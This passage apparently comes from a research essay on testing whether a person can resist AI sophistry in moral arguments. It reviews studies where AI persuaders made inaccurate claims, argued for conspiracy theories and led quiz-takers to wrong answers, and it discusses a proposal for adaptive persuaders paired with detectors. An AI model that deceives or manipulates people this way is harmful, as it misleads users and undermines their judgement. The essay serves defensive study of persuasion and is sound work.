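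The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 1.6 points). In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and were asked to donate to Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

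Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 models to find out what makes AI persuasive, and checked the models' factual claims. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Telling models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would shift a person's opinion most. Sending that reply made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive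 and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of saying more rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Neither study measures discernment. Both count a persuader as successful when people move towards the assigned opinion, but people with excellent judgement would also move if the arguments were good. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This is a bad sign, but it concerns facts that are hard to check during a chat, whereas Ana can find a planted flaw by thinking about the text.

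The studies also provide little evidence about adaptation to one person's weaknesses. In the earlier study, giving models a person's opinions or demographic details added only about 0.4 points. Those models had no record of which bad arguments the person had fallen for before, and such a record would be more useful to a sophist than the person's age or party.

### A proposal to harden human defences

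Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed using adaptive persuaders to make people harder to fool. The procedure is:

1. In a secure setting, developers optimise a persuader to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false.
2. A second AI system studies the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques in terms that people can understand.
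3. Developers train a simpler detector to recognise these techniques and warn people about them.
4. The persuader tries again on people who have the detector, so it has to find new techniques. The cycle repeats until it finds no more.

Tom Davidson mainly wants to help people supervise AI systems, for instance when they judge debates. But he also suggests using the list of techniques to educate people and testing whether they become less vulnerable, which is close to the purpose of Ana's tutor.

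He separates techniques that work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths from those that work much better for truths, such as deductive reasoning. A detector might report that deceptive AI systems use a technique three times as often as truthful ones. If half of the AI systems Ana meets are deceptive, an argument that uses the technique has a 75% chance of coming from a deceptive one. If only one in ten is deceptive, the chance is 25%, and she would usually be wrong to reject the argument for that reason alone.

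Davidson offers no experiment and lists several weaknesses in the approach. People may be unable to understand some techniques, others may work only in one setting, and the approach would not scale to superintelligent AI.

Another commenter on the forum, Wei Dai, asked whether the proposal would work in philosophy. We have no list of philosophical statements that we can be very sure are true or false, and we don't clearly understand which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some kinds of deception might also occur only in philosophy, so people could not learn to resist them by practising on other subjects.

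Lukas Finnveden replied that people might learn to recognise misleading arguments on questions where they can find out the answer, and then apply the skill where they can't. Dai thought this could help, but he also thought philosophical reasoning might partly be a different kind of thinking.

### How far planted flaws meet the objection

Designers who plant flaws in arguments don't need a list of moral truths, because they label arguments rather than conclusions. People who disagree about organ donation can still agree that the freedom to refuse is no reason to prefer opt-out. So a persuader can practise sophistry on a moral question, and researchers can tell when it has succeeded, without anyone settling the question.

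This works only for flaws that people on both sides can recognise. Ana might be asked to imagine a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others, and to conclude from her horror that results are not all that matters. Some philosophers would count her reaction as evidence. Others would say it is not evidence and the argument merely exploits it. Designers can't label the argument without taking a side, so they would have to leave it out, and Ana's score would not reflect how she handles such arguments.

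A persuader can also mislead with sound arguments by choosing which ones to present. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It raised their belief by 11.9 points when it was free to lie. When it had to use accurate claims, it sometimes refused to argue for the theory, but on average it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

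A moral persuader could give Ana ten sound arguments for opt-out and none for opt-in. She would be right to accept all ten and would get a perfect score, but she would come away with a one-sided view. Davidson similarly mentions that a detector searching text for manipulation would miss what an AI system tactically leaves out. Researchers could test for one-sidedness separately by asking Ana for the best opposing argument after a one-sided series.

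Designers can test part of Finnveden's suggestion by leaving some kinds of flaw out of the tutoring. If Ana learns about circular arguments and then gets better at spotting arguments that prove too much, her skill has transferred to a flaw the tutoring didn't cover. But it may not extend to flaws that experts haven't identified, and no answer key can show whether it does.

### The arithmetic of trying again

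Suppose Ana accepts 20% of flawed arguments, and that each of her answers is independent of the others. She has a 0.8 chance of rejecting any one of them, so her chance of rejecting five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that she accepts at least one is therefore about 67%. In general, if F is the share of flawed arguments she accepts and n is the number of attempts, the chance is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

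| Flawed arguments accepted | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |

With unlimited attempts, a persuader would eventually succeed with anyone whose F stays above zero, so a test needs a fixed number of attempts.

To bring her five-attempt risk down to 20%, Ana would have to accept only 4.4% of flawed arguments. On the bell-curve model, if her d′ is 1.05, she accepts 58% of sound arguments when she accepts 20% of flawed ones. If she raised her threshold until F was 4.4%, she would accept only 25% of sound arguments. To keep accepting 58% of them at that F, she would need a d′ of about 1.9. A persistent sophist therefore makes blanket scepticism more tempting, and scoring Ana only on how often she was fooled would encourage it.

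Ana might accept one bad argument without changing her mind about organ donation. The formula gives the chance that she makes at least one mistake, so researchers would have to measure her opinion separately.

### Why attempts are not independent

Real attempts affect one another. The invented acceptance rates below all start at 20% or average 20% across learners.

| What happens | Acceptance rate over five attempts | At least one acceptance |
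|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 20% each time | 67% |
| Ana grows warier | 20%, 16%, 12%, 8%, 4% | 48% |
| The persuader finds her weak spot | 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% | 84% |
| Learners differ from one another | 5% each time for half of them, 35% for the rest | 56% |

In the last row, the gullible half account for most of the acceptances, often several each, so fewer people are fooled at least once than if everyone accepted at the average rate.

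In a quiz experiment, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found signs of growing wariness and of differences between people, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten questions, mostly factual, each with two possible answers. A persuader in a chat window argued for the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and for the wrong answer to the others.

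| Persuader | Agreement when it argued for the right answer | Agreement when it argued for the wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 1.3 | −0.55 |
| People paid for success | 85% | 35% | 1.4 | −0.33 |

The last two columns apply signal detection theory to the averages. On these figures, Claude's advantage over the human persuaders came mostly from making people readier to agree. A d′ above 1 doesn't show that people judged the arguments well, because they already knew many of the answers and got 70% right without a persuader.

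Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. People may have been getting better at spotting its bad arguments, but they may also have begun to distrust Claude. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer that Claude argued against, they agreed with Claude 60% of the time instead of 73%, counting both its right and wrong answers. Well-informed people would have had this experience more often, which might explain the drop, but the human persuaders' success hardly changed after similar experiences.

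People also varied widely in how often they followed Claude to a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. With about five such questions per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22 points, so some people were probably much easier to mislead than others.

Persuaders in the quiz could respond to what a person wrote in the chat, but the experiment did not measure whether adapting to someone's weaknesses made them more successful. How much this adaptation would help a sophist is an open question.

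### An adaptive test for Ana

A test could combine repeated attempts with an answer key in this way:

1. Designers prepare sound and flawed arguments on many moral topics. Experts check them all in advance.
2. For each topic, the computer randomly gives Ana an honest persuader, which may use only the sound arguments, or a dishonest one, which may use only the flawed ones.
3. The persuader makes exactly five attempts, each with a different argument for the same conclusion. Ana accepts or rejects each one and rates her confidence. The persuader sees her answers and uses them to choose its next argument.
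4. All five attempts take place even if she accepts the first. Otherwise only the people who were hardest to persuade would reach the later ones.
5. Ana's tutor has covered three of the six kinds of flaw, and other learners' tutors have covered the other three. A difference between taught and untaught flaws then can't arise merely because some are harder to see.

The persuader chooses arguments instead of writing them because nobody could check a new one before Ana read it. This makes it weaker than a real sophist, who can invent arguments and answer her objections, so the test may still overstate her resistance.

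The honest persuader needs the same chance to adapt. If only dishonest persuaders tried again, Ana could treat persistence as a sign of dishonesty. Including an honest persuader also means that Ana would make mistakes by rejecting everything, as these invented figures illustrate. The last two columns assume independent attempts.

| Learner | Sound arguments accepted | Taught flaws accepted | Untaught flaws accepted | Fooled at least once by five taught flaws | Fooled at least once by five untaught flaws |
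|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorised the taught flaws | 70% | 10% | 50% | 41% | 97% |
| Is better at finding flaws in general | 70% | 20% | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| Rejects nearly everything | 5% | 5% | 5% | 23% | 23% |

The memoriser would rank above the learner with the more general skill on a fixed test of taught flaws, but below that learner against a dishonest persuader that switched to untaught flaws. The learner who rejects nearly everything is fooled least often in both columns, but has a d′ of zero because they accept sound arguments no more often than flawed ones.

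Researchers should calculate d′ from all the answers. Counting who was convinced at least once overstates how often people accept the honest persuader's arguments, because someone who accepts only 30% of sound arguments would accept at least one of five 83% of the time.

Ana may also decide after two bad arguments that this persuader is dishonest and reject the next three unread. That is sensible, but her rejections then reflect her trust in the persuader rather than her ability to judge arguments. The test can mix the topics and hide which arguments come from the same persuader, so that she has to judge each one by its reasons.

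To test whether adaptation matters, researchers could pair Ana with a learner who has had the same tutoring and give him the same arguments, in the same order, that the persuader chose for her. If people accept more flawed arguments from sequences chosen for them than from sequences chosen for someone else, the persuaders have found weaknesses specific to individual learners.

Adaptation makes errors in the answer key more harmful too. If the experts have mislabelled a good argument as flawed, people will tend to accept it, and a dishonest persuader that looks for whatever works will use it often. Ana would then lose marks for judging correctly. Experts should therefore re-examine the arguments labelled flawed that persuaded people most often before anyone calculates the scores.

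### Consent before the test

Researchers would expose people to bad arguments chosen to persuade them, about questions that may matter to them. Ana should know beforehand that many of the arguments are flawed and that a program will choose them based on her answers. She should see the list of topics and be able to drop any of them. Someone whose father is waiting for a transplant may not want to read sophistical arguments about organ donation. The persuader should not have access to her personal details or be able to flatter or threaten her.

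A warning will probably make Ana more careful than she would be at home. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues told people only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Ana needs a clearer instruction because her task is to look for flaws. Her score will show how well she can judge arguments when she is trying to, not how often she would be fooled when off guard. Measuring that would require hiding the test's purpose, which is harder to justify when the arguments may change someone's moral views.

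### Correcting beliefs afterwards

After the test, Ana should learn which arguments were flawed and why. Research on conspiracy theories suggests that a prompt correction can work. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues used an AI system without safeguards, which raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. They then told people that the system had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

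A fall below the starting point would be a fault in Ana's case, though it is welcome when the belief is a false conspiracy theory. Learning that an argument for opt-out was flawed removes a reason for her to support opt-out but gives her no reason to oppose it. Researchers should tell her this plainly in the debriefing and give her the best sound arguments on both sides. They should record her opinion before the test, after it and after the debriefing. They shouldn't try to push her back to her first opinion, since an honest persuader may have changed her mind for a good reason.

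Those corrections were measured immediately, so they may not last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations lowered belief in new conspiracy theories about attacks on political figures. One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was lower in only some analyses. A test of moral arguments should include a follow-up several weeks later, with another explanation for anyone who still relies on a flawed argument.

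Debriefing also complicates the delayed test in the basic design, because a good debriefing is a lesson in spotting flaws. People debriefed after the first test may do better on the second, whether or not they had a tutor. But researchers can't fairly leave people misled for two weeks to avoid this. The basic design already allows researchers to give the first test to only part of each group, so they could debrief those people right after it and the rest right after the delayed test.

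Finally, the results could help sophists. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Davidson's proposal, warned that research into effective deception would give people the techniques before everyone had learned to resist them. The risk is practical, since the model that picked the most persuasive replies in the 2025 study had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations. For their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues released their data and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Researchers who run an adaptive test could likewise publish the scores and some sample arguments, and show only independent checkers which flawed arguments worked on which people.
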